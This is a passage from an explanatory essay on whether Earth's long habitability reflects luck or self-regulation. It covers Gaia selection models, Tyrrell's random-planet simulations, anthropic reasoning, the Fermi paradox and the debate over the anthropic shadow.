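Gaia's defenders have since looked for forms of selection that work without reproduction. In selection by survival, many separate biospheres start out with different properties, and after billions of years only the stable ones remain. In sequential selection, which Lenton and colleagues set out in 2018, one planet goes through different arrangements over time. Life that wrecks its surroundings collapses and then regrows, and this repeats until a stable arrangement forms and lasts.

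In *Selection Principles for Gaia*, Arthur and Nicholson (2019) argue that both ideas make Gaia a kind of observer effect. Arthur and Nicholson (2024) show why in *Does Gaia Play Dice?*, where a die stands for a living planet and the number showing is how many turns its biosphere will last. If a player rolls a thousand dice once and removes each when its turns run out, the average number on the remaining dice rises steadily, even though no die's number has changed.

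For sequential selection, the player rolls a single die, waits for as many turns as it shows, and rolls again. A ten-sided die averages 5.5 per roll, but someone who glances at the table at a random moment will see 7 on average, because a ten stays there ten times as long as a one. As before, the rolls themselves do not improve. Both mechanisms give the same kind of explanation as Waltham for why observers see a stable planet.

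In Arthur and Nicholson's own proposal, the player adds another die whenever the highest number comes up, and from then on counts only the highest die in each roll. The expected number now rises with time. On Earth, dormant microbes, sheltered refuges and the exchange of genes between species could have a similar effect, so that life restarts after each collapse with a richer stock than before. If this is right, inhabited planets tend to become more stable with age, and observer selection is not needed to explain Earth's stability.

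However, Boyle, Moody and colleagues (2025) point out in *Persistence selection between simulated biogeochemical cycle variants* that sequential selection assumes no collapse is ever final, which is close to assuming what Gaia was supposed to explain. No collapse in Earth's past was final, but we could not have observed a history in which one was, so observer selection is still part of the explanation.

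Arthur and Nicholson (2023), in *A Gaian Habitable Zone*, partly answer this objection with a simulated ecology that can go extinct. When they set the background temperature well above the one its species preferred, about 9% of runs died out within 100,000 generations, compared with 3% at the preferred temperature. Among the survivors, the share with comfortable temperatures kept growing because runs moved from bad states to good ones, so the trend was not a sampling effect. However, the species are abstract and the model has no carbon cycle or geology.

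Earth's record gives this idea some support. Lenton notes that background extinction rates have fallen and that swings in the carbon cycle have generally shrunk since the last great glaciations. But those glaciations came between about 720 and 635 million years ago, after more than three billion years of life, which is late if the planet was becoming more stable over time.

Boyle and colleagues look for competition within a single planet. In their model, living things recycle a nutrient by two routes, and the by-products of one route change the climate so that an organism essential to the other can no longer grow. They see a historical parallel in the rise of oxygen, which shut the older, oxygen-free nutrient cycle out of most of the planet. They put the probability of the necessary chain of events at roughly one in twenty. Observer selection plays no part, because both routes operate on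 the same planet and one displaces the other. But the route that wins need not benefit life as a whole, and in the model the average level of the nutrient fell when one route won. The mechanism therefore adds something like Darwinian competition to Gaia but does not explain why Gaia would produce mild climates.

In *A whole-planet model of the Earth without life for terrestrial exoplanet studies*, Gilbert-Janizek, Barnes and colleagues (2026) simulated a lifeless Earth from its core to its atmosphere, starting 50 million years after its formation. After 4.5 billion years, the model matched 19 measurements of pre-industrial Earth, including its temperature and carbon dioxide. The researchers conclude that life "may not be required" to keep a planet habitable.

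Eleven of the 19 measurements concern the planet's interior, and Gilbert-Janizek and colleagues did not test the model against the early Earth because conditions then are too uncertain. The model's match with present-day Earth shows that a lifeless Earth could have reached a climate like today's, but it does not show how often such planets would do so, or that life had no effect on Earth's climate.

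### A hundred thousand random planets

Tyrrell's simulation addresses the question of how often. He reduced a planet's climate to one equation:

dT/dt = f(T) + φt

T is the surface temperature and t is the time since life began. f(T) is the net rate at which all the feedbacks together warm or cool the planet at that temperature. The last term is a slow trend, such as the brightening of a star, and its strength φ differs from planet to planet.

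To create a planet, Tyrrell picked between 2 and 20 temperatures, evenly spaced from −10 to 60 °C. He drew a random warming or cooling rate at each, with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 100 °C per thousand years, and joined the points with straight lines. Where the line falls through zero, the planet has a stable temperature, because it cools when slightly warmer than that and warms when slightly cooler. Where the line rises through zero, any small change in temperature grows. He also drew φ at random, with warming and cooling trends equally likely.

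Each run began at a random temperature and lasted three billion years, or until the planet left the habitable range. Random temperature shocks represented asteroid impacts and supervolcano eruptions. An average planet would face about 12,000 small shocks of around 2 °C, 220 of around 8 °C, and two or three of around 32 °C.

Tyrrell generated 100,000 planets and ran each 100 times. A planet's feedbacks and trend stayed the same in every run, but the shocks and starting temperature were new each time. Of the 10 million runs, 1.45% succeeded. The table compares the results with those expected at the same success rate if only luck mattered, or if only the planet's own properties mattered.

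| | Luck alone | Simulation | Planet's properties alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planets that survived at least once in 100 runs | About 77% | 8.7% | 1.45% |
| Planets that survived all 100 runs | None | 1 in 100,000 | 1.45% |
| Chance that a planet which survived once survives a rerun | 1.45% | 39% | 100% |

The 39% figure is the most relevant to Earth, which has had one run and survived it. A survivor's chance of surviving a rerun is about 27 times that of a random planet, so survivors mostly have better feedbacks than average. Even so, the same planet would have failed more often than not with different shocks. Observer selection therefore favours both good regulation and good fortune, and observers should expect their planet to have had some of each.

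Tyrrell also simulated a planet with no feedbacks, and it did not stay habitable in any of its 1,000 runs. This is weaker evidence against Waltham than it seems, because a thousand failures are compatible with a success rate of one in a million, which would still produce many habitable planets in a universe of 10²² stars. The simulated planet is also unphysical, because nothing reverses a shock. The cooling after a volcanic eruption would be permanent there, whereas on Earth it fades within about ten years. Waltham's lucky planets do have a basic feedback, since they radiate more heat when they warm.

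Tyrrell's result may depend on his drawing feedbacks at random. He gave his planets no overall bias towards stability, and he admits that this could be wrong. Heat loss favours stability on every planet, while ice and water vapour work against it on any planet with oceans. He tried 37 variations, including a bias towards stability, and every one gave a mixture of luck and regulation, although the success rates differed greatly.

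That robustness is less impressive than it sounds, because almost any model with varied planets and random shocks will land somewhere between pure luck and pure regulation. The simulation cannot determine the proportion of each, which is the important question, without data on how real feedbacks vary. If most watery planets share a strong thermostat, as in the more successful versions of Coy's model, luck explains little of their long habitability.

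Langbert and Apai (2026), in *Not Earth-like Yet Temperate?*, take a middle position. They give every planet three feedbacks known from Earth (heat loss, reflective ice and weathering) and an unknown fourth. In more than 20,000 simulations, a positive (destabilising) fourth feedback reduced the chance of a temperate climate, but a negative (stabilising) one did not. An Earth-like thermostat therefore does not guarantee a temperate climate if other planets also have strong destabilising feedbacks that Earth lacks.

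### Tests on other planets

Observations of other planets could test Waltham's argument. It requires most planets that start out with oceans to lose their habitable climates, and a survey could show that they do not. Tyrrell likewise expects most apparent twins of Earth to turn out to be uninhabitable. If a thermostat works almost everywhere, most old planets with oceans at suitable distances from their stars should still be habitable. These predictions differ so much that a few dozen well-observed planets could do much to decide between them. Earth's own past is a poor test because it would look mild on any account. Critics who say that anthropic reasoning predicts little and that nothing could refute it are largely right about that past.

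A survey of planets could also test which kind of regulation operates. Coy and colleagues cite proposals to locate the inner edge of the habitable zone by observing many planets, which might reveal how strong weathering is elsewhere. Lenton's test for Gaia relies on stars brightening as they age, which moves the habitable zone outwards and leaves old planets near its inner edge. If life prolongs habitability, inhabited planets should be most common near that edge, and some should be closer to their star than a lifeless planet could be while remaining habitable. If biospheres usually die out early, inhabited planets should be spread evenly across the zone. A slow origin of life would also concentrate inhabited planets towards the inner edge, but not past it. Arthur and Nicholson add that, if memory works as they propose, the chemical signs of life in a planet's air should on average grow stronger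 as the planet ages.

Nobody has yet been able to run these tests. The James Webb Space Telescope is best suited to studying planets around red dwarfs, and Coy and colleagues noted in 2025 that observations had not yet established what the atmospheres of rocky planets around these stars contain. Studying planets like Earth around stars like the Sun requires the Habitable Worlds Observatory, a space telescope with a mirror at least six metres across, which is still a future mission as of 2026.

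## What Earth's survival implies for alien life and future risk

Earth is the only old ocean planet whose history we know, and it will remain so until telescopes can survey others. The conclusions we can draw from its survival, about other planets and about its own future, depend partly on how observers should reason from their own existence.

### Reasoning from one survivor

In a simple example, two hypotheses seem equally likely before anyone takes Earth's survival into account. If climates usually regulate themselves, a tenth of suitable planets might stay habitable long enough for observers to evolve. If survival takes luck, perhaps only one in a million does. The example assumes that the universe has 10¹⁹ suitable planets, one for every thousand stars, and that every surviving planet produces the same number of observers. There would then be 10¹⁸ planets with observers if climates usually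 regulate themselves, and 10¹³ if survival takes luck.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's self-sampling assumption is that people should reason as if they were random members of their reference class, the group of observers they count as comparable to themselves. Under either hypothesis, all observers live on surviving planets, so living on one favours neither hypothesis and the odds stay at 1 to 1. This result holds only if there are a great many planets. If the universe had a single suitable planet, the chance that observers existed would be one in ten under regulation and one in a million under luck, and their existence would favour regulation by 100,000 to 1.

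Under the self-indication assumption, existing is evidence for hypotheses with more observers, in proportion to their number. This favours regulation over luck by 10¹⁸ to 10¹³, or 100,000 to 1, however large the universe is. The ratio would be smaller if, under the luck hypothesis, each surviving planet had more observers or there were more suitable planets to begin with.

Neither self-sampling nor self-indication makes Earth's survival evidence for luck. The self-sampling result is compatible with Waltham's argument, since he claims only that observers would see a long mild past anyway. But anyone who accepts self-indication needs strong independent evidence before believing that luck kept Earth habitable.

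Both rules have well-known problems. *Cosmic Fine Tuning and the Multiverse Hypothesis* (2012) argues that self-sampling isn't specified in enough detail to construct the reference class, and the choice of class can determine the answer. If the class included microbes, many of its members would live on planets whose climates later failed, and being on a planet that survived would favour regulation after all. Self-sampling also leads to the doomsday argument, which Olum (2000) tries to rebut in *The doomsday argument and the number of possible observers*. Under self-sampling, a person has a 50% chance of being among the first 100 billion humans if 200 billion people ever live, but only a 0.05% chance if 200 trillion do. Birth order alone therefore favours the shorter future by a thousand to one.

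Self-indication cancels the doomsday argument because the longer future contains a thousand times more people one could have been. But it also leads to the presumptuous philosopher problem, which *Is Many Likelier than Few?* calls the best test of such rules. In this scenario, physicists are about to run an experiment to choose between two theories, one of which implies a trillion times more observers. The philosopher tells them not to bother, since that theory is already a trillion times likelier. Self-indication would likewise nearly settle the argument about Earth's climate without any geological evidence. Olum accepts the philosopher's conclusion if the theories started out about equally likely. Most people find that hard to accept, and no rule has won general agreement.

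### The Fermi paradox

Many of the Galaxy's 200 billion planets are older than Earth. A civilisation that spread between the stars, even slowly, could have crossed the Galaxy many times by now. Yet nobody has found a visitor, a signal or an artefact. This is the Fermi paradox, named after the physicist Enrico Fermi, who is said to have asked where everybody was.

Waltham writes in *Space Oddity* that on most Earth-like worlds, life either dies out or never develops far enough to produce sentient beings. If so, simple life could be common and sentient beings extremely rare.

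The more unusual properties observers need, the rarer their planets will be. In *Is Earth Special?*, Waltham gives the example of twelve independent properties, each found on one planet in ten, and concludes that Earth would almost certainly be the only planet in the Galaxy with all of them. This is slightly too strong, because among 2 × 10¹¹ planets the expected number of others is 0.2, which leaves an 18% chance of at least one. The visible universe, with some 10²² stars and about one planet for each, would have ten billion planets with all twelve properties. For Earth to be unique there, observers would have to need about 22 such properties.

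The estimate depends heavily on whether the properties are independent. A planet's magnetic field and its plate tectonics both depend on how its interior cools, so a planet with one may be more likely to have the other. If the twelve properties came in six pairs, and having one member of a pair guaranteed the other, one planet in a million would have all twelve, or 200,000 planets in the Galaxy. Properties that tended to exclude each other would lower the number. Nobody knows the correlations well enough to calculate it reliably.

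The economist Robin Hanson calls whatever stops dead matter from becoming a visible interstellar civilisation the Great Filter. On his blog, Overcoming Bias, he took Waltham's 2011 orbital tests as confirmation that the need for an orbit that keeps the climate stable is a sizeable part of the filter. Later simulations have undermined the planetary half of those tests, so they no longer confirm this.

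If Waltham is right that few planets stay habitable for as long as Earth has, the apparent absence of alien civilisations is less reason to worry about humanity's future. If 200 billion planets have produced no visible civilisation, the average planet's chance of producing one is probably below about one in 200 billion. If only one planet in a million keeps a habitable climate, everything else, from the origin of life to the survival of technological societies, has to reduce the chance by a further factor of 200,000. If a tenth of planets keep habitable climates, the remaining factor is 20 billion, and more of it may lie ahead of humanity, for instance in a tendency of civilisations to destroy themselves.

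The self-indication assumption undermines this reassurance because it favours hypotheses on which many planets reach humanity's present stage. If many do, and we still see no sign of other civilisations, then most must fail after reaching it.

In *The Case for a Gaian Bottleneck* (2016), Aditya Chopra and Charles Lineweaver offer a rival explanation for the silence. They propose that life starts often but rarely evolves fast enough to regulate greenhouse gases and reflectivity before its planet overheats or freezes. Early extinction is then the normal fate of life, much as in Waltham's account. But Waltham attributes the exceptions to trends that happened to cancel and could stop doing so, while Chopra and Lineweaver attribute them to regulation by life, which should continue.

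Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord argue in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (2018) that the lack of any sign of alien civilisations needs no special explanation. Their simplest example multiplies nine factors to give the chance of a civilisation at any one star. Each factor could be anything from 0 to 0.2. Using the average of 0.1 for each gives 100 civilisations among 100 billion stars, which makes an empty galaxy look impossible. But if several factors happen to be small, their product is tiny, and when the calculation includes the full range for each factor, the galaxy is empty more than a fifth of the time. With realistic uncertainties, they find a substantial chance that humanity is alone even in the visible universe. The lack of alien signals therefore supports Waltham only weakly, because the small factors could include the origin of life or intelligence as well as the chance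 of a climate staying habitable.

### The anthropic shadow

If observers see only histories that allowed them to exist, their own past may look safer than it was. In *Anthropic Shadow* (2010), Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom argue that this makes people underestimate the risk of catastrophes that could have prevented their existence.

Their simplest model has one possible catastrophe, such as a supervolcanic eruption, with probability P in a given period. If it happens, humanity survives with probability Q. Take 1,000 planets with P = 0.5 and Q = 0.1. On 500 of them nothing happens. The other 500 have an eruption, which people survive on only 50. That leaves 550 planets with observers, and 50 of those, or 9%, have an eruption in their past. In general:

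share of survivors with a catastrophe in their past = PQ / (1 − P + PQ)

The true probability of 50% is 5.5 times the 9% that survivors would estimate from their own history. For rare catastrophes, this ratio approaches 1/Q, where Q is the probability of surviving one, so it grows without limit as the catastrophes become deadlier. Ćirković and colleagues conclude that historical records give no reassurance about events that nobody could survive.

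Piet Hut and Martin Rees argued in 1983 that particle colliders are safe because cosmic rays have struck the Earth and Moon for 4.5 billion years at higher energies than any collider could reach, without destroying either. Ćirković and colleagues dispute this argument, among others, on the grounds that nobody could have observed such a catastrophe, however high the risk.

The anthropic shadow matters most where people estimate a risk mainly from Earth's own past. Astronomers can count asteroids and watch stars explode in other galaxies, so estimates of impact and supernova risk depend less on Earth's record. Supervolcanoes are harder to study beyond Earth. Ćirković and colleagues point to Earth's lack of large, recent craters as a possible sign of the shadow. But large impacts are rare, so a short recent period would contain few of them anyway.

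Waltham's argument seems to extend the anthropic shadow to the whole climate. We could only have evolved on a planet that stayed habitable, so if luck kept Earth that way, its billions of years without a runaway greenhouse or a permanent freeze may lead us to underestimate how easily one could happen.

### The case against the shadow

Thomas (2024) argues in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* that there is no bias to correct. The figure of 5.5 describes what survivors would find if they already knew P, but people studying the past are trying to infer P from what they have found.

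Suppose the geological record covers eleven periods and contains one eruption, and Q is again 0.1. We can compare a risk of 1/11 per period, which matches the record, with the much higher risk of 1/2.

| | Risk of 1/11 | Risk of 1/2 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of surviving all eleven periods | 39% | 0.14% |
| Chance that survivors find exactly one eruption | 9.9% | 39% |
| Chance of both | 3.9% | 0.054% |

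Among survivors, a record with one eruption is about four times more likely if the risk is 1/2 than if it is 1/11. This is the effect that Ćirković and colleagues describe. But survival itself is about 280 times more likely if the risk is 1/11. Together the two facts favour 1/11 by about 72 to 1, exactly the ratio that one head in eleven coin flips would give. The survival chance of 0.1 multiplies both figures in the bottom row, so it cancels out. Thomas accuses those who believe in the anthropic shadow of neglecting base rates, because they consider only the evidence in the record and overlook the fact of survival.

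Thomas argues that humanity's survival can be evidence of low risk, though a defender of the anthropic shadow might object that humans couldn't have observed their own extinction. Thomas imagines a Martian called Jill, who would exist whatever happened on Earth. She could have watched an eruption wipe out humanity, so she can treat its survival as evidence of low risk. Jack, on Earth, can know everything she knows about eruptions. He also knows that he is Jack, but this has no bearing on volcanic risk, so he can draw the same conclusion.

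In *Against Anthropic Shadow*, Toby Crisford uses two guns to argue that survival is evidence about risk. One gun fires 999 times in 1,000 and the other once in 1,000. A player picks one at random, points it at their own head, pulls the trigger and survives. The player should keep the same gun for a second round, because it is probably the one that rarely fires. Players who keep the same gun survive both rounds about half the time, while players who switch survive both about once in a thousand.

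The argument also affects estimates of natural extinction risk. Thomas discusses a 2019 paper by Andrew Snyder-Beattie, Toby Ord and Michael Bonsall, which estimated the risk from humanity's 200,000 years of survival. Surviving that long is a million times more likely if the annual risk is one in 100 million than if it is one in 14,000. They worried that this result might be misleading if observers need a long time to develop. Thomas replies that humans still did not die out during that time, so all of it counts as evidence.

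### Our planet and all planets

The shadow can return if many planets share the same unknown risk, because some planets will then have survivors whatever the risk is. Suppose the risk of extinction in a period is equally likely to be 1/2 or 1/10, and observers on a planet have survived the first of two periods. With a single planet, both sampling rules lower the probability of the higher risk from 50% to about 36%. In an online discussion that Rose (2024) started about Thomas's paper, Lukas Finnveden calculated that with two planets, self-sampling lowers it only to 38.5%. Another participant, Trammell, attributed the difference to the doomsday argument, and Finnveden found this convincing.

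Self-sampling keeps the probability at 50%, and so gives the full shadow, only if there are a huge number of planets and the reference class contains only observers at the same point in their planet's history. Crisford doubts that anyone can define "the same point" for alien worlds, and adds that Bostrom himself distrusts anthropic conclusions that depend so heavily on the choice of reference class. Self-indication gives a probability of 36% regardless of the number of planets.

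Much of the confusion comes from mixing doubt about Earth with doubt about planets in general. If the universe were known to contain equal numbers of robust and fragile planets, and a tenth of the robust ones survived but only one in a million of the fragile ones, robust planets would have 100,000 times as many observers. Both sampling rules would then agree that Earth is almost certainly robust, so its survival would be strong evidence about which kind of planet it is. Tyrrell's simulations show a smaller effect of the same kind. The chance of success was 1.45% on the first run, but 39% when the survivors were rerun.

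Self-sampling and self-indication disagree, as before, when we are unsure whether robust planets are common or exist at all. Waltham's thesis concerns this question, since it says that hardly any planet has a strong thermostat. Earth's record of survival can't resolve the disagreement, but evidence from rocks, climate models and other planets might.

Whether Earth's long habitability was lucky makes little difference to the risk over the next few centuries. If habitability ends through sudden disasters that strike at a constant rate, a one-in-a-million chance of lasting four billion years implies about 3.5 such disasters per billion years, or a risk of about one in three million per century. A one-in-ten chance implies about 0.6 per billion years. A 100,000-fold difference in the chance of survival therefore corresponds to only a sixfold difference in the disaster rate. Waltham proposes a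 different kind of luck, a close match between slow trends, which would take millions of years to end.

### Could people end the luck?

A low risk of natural disaster does not mean that people can safely disturb the climate. Turchin (2022), in *A Pin and a Balloon*, accepts that even with a strong shadow, a natural disaster is probably millions of years away, but argues that the shadow also implies what he calls anthropic fragility. A planet that has stayed habitable by luck may be close to a threshold that a small human disturbance could push it across, much as an overfilled balloon can hang undisturbed for some time and still burst at the touch of a pin.

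Turchin takes most seriously the danger of a moist greenhouse, a state with an average temperature of around 65 °C, in which water vapour would keep the planet hot. Judging by the geological record, any threshold for triggering it seems to be at least 15 °C above present temperatures. Turchin suggests dividing such estimates by about ten to account for observer selection, though he doesn't derive that factor. This would put the threshold between 1.5 and 4.5 °C.

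The record of past warmth is also better evidence than Turchin allows. He criticises a 2013 study by Ramirez and colleagues for ignoring survival bias. The study argued that life flourished in the hot mid-Cretaceous, about 100 million years ago, and that temperatures then cannot have been high enough to set off a moist greenhouse. Survival bias can hide disasters that struck other planets, but it can't change what Earth's climate did when it was hot. In the reconstruction by Judd and colleagues, Earth's average temperature reached 36 °C, about 21 °C above today's, and no runaway greenhouse followed.

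Turchin's better point is that conditions have changed. The Sun is now about 1% brighter than in the mid-Cretaceous, carbon dioxide is rising unusually fast, and cold conditions may have let more methane build up in permafrost and under the sea. Any of these could make a given amount of warming more dangerous than it used to be. Climate physics would be needed to work out how much more dangerous even if luck had played no part in Earth's past.
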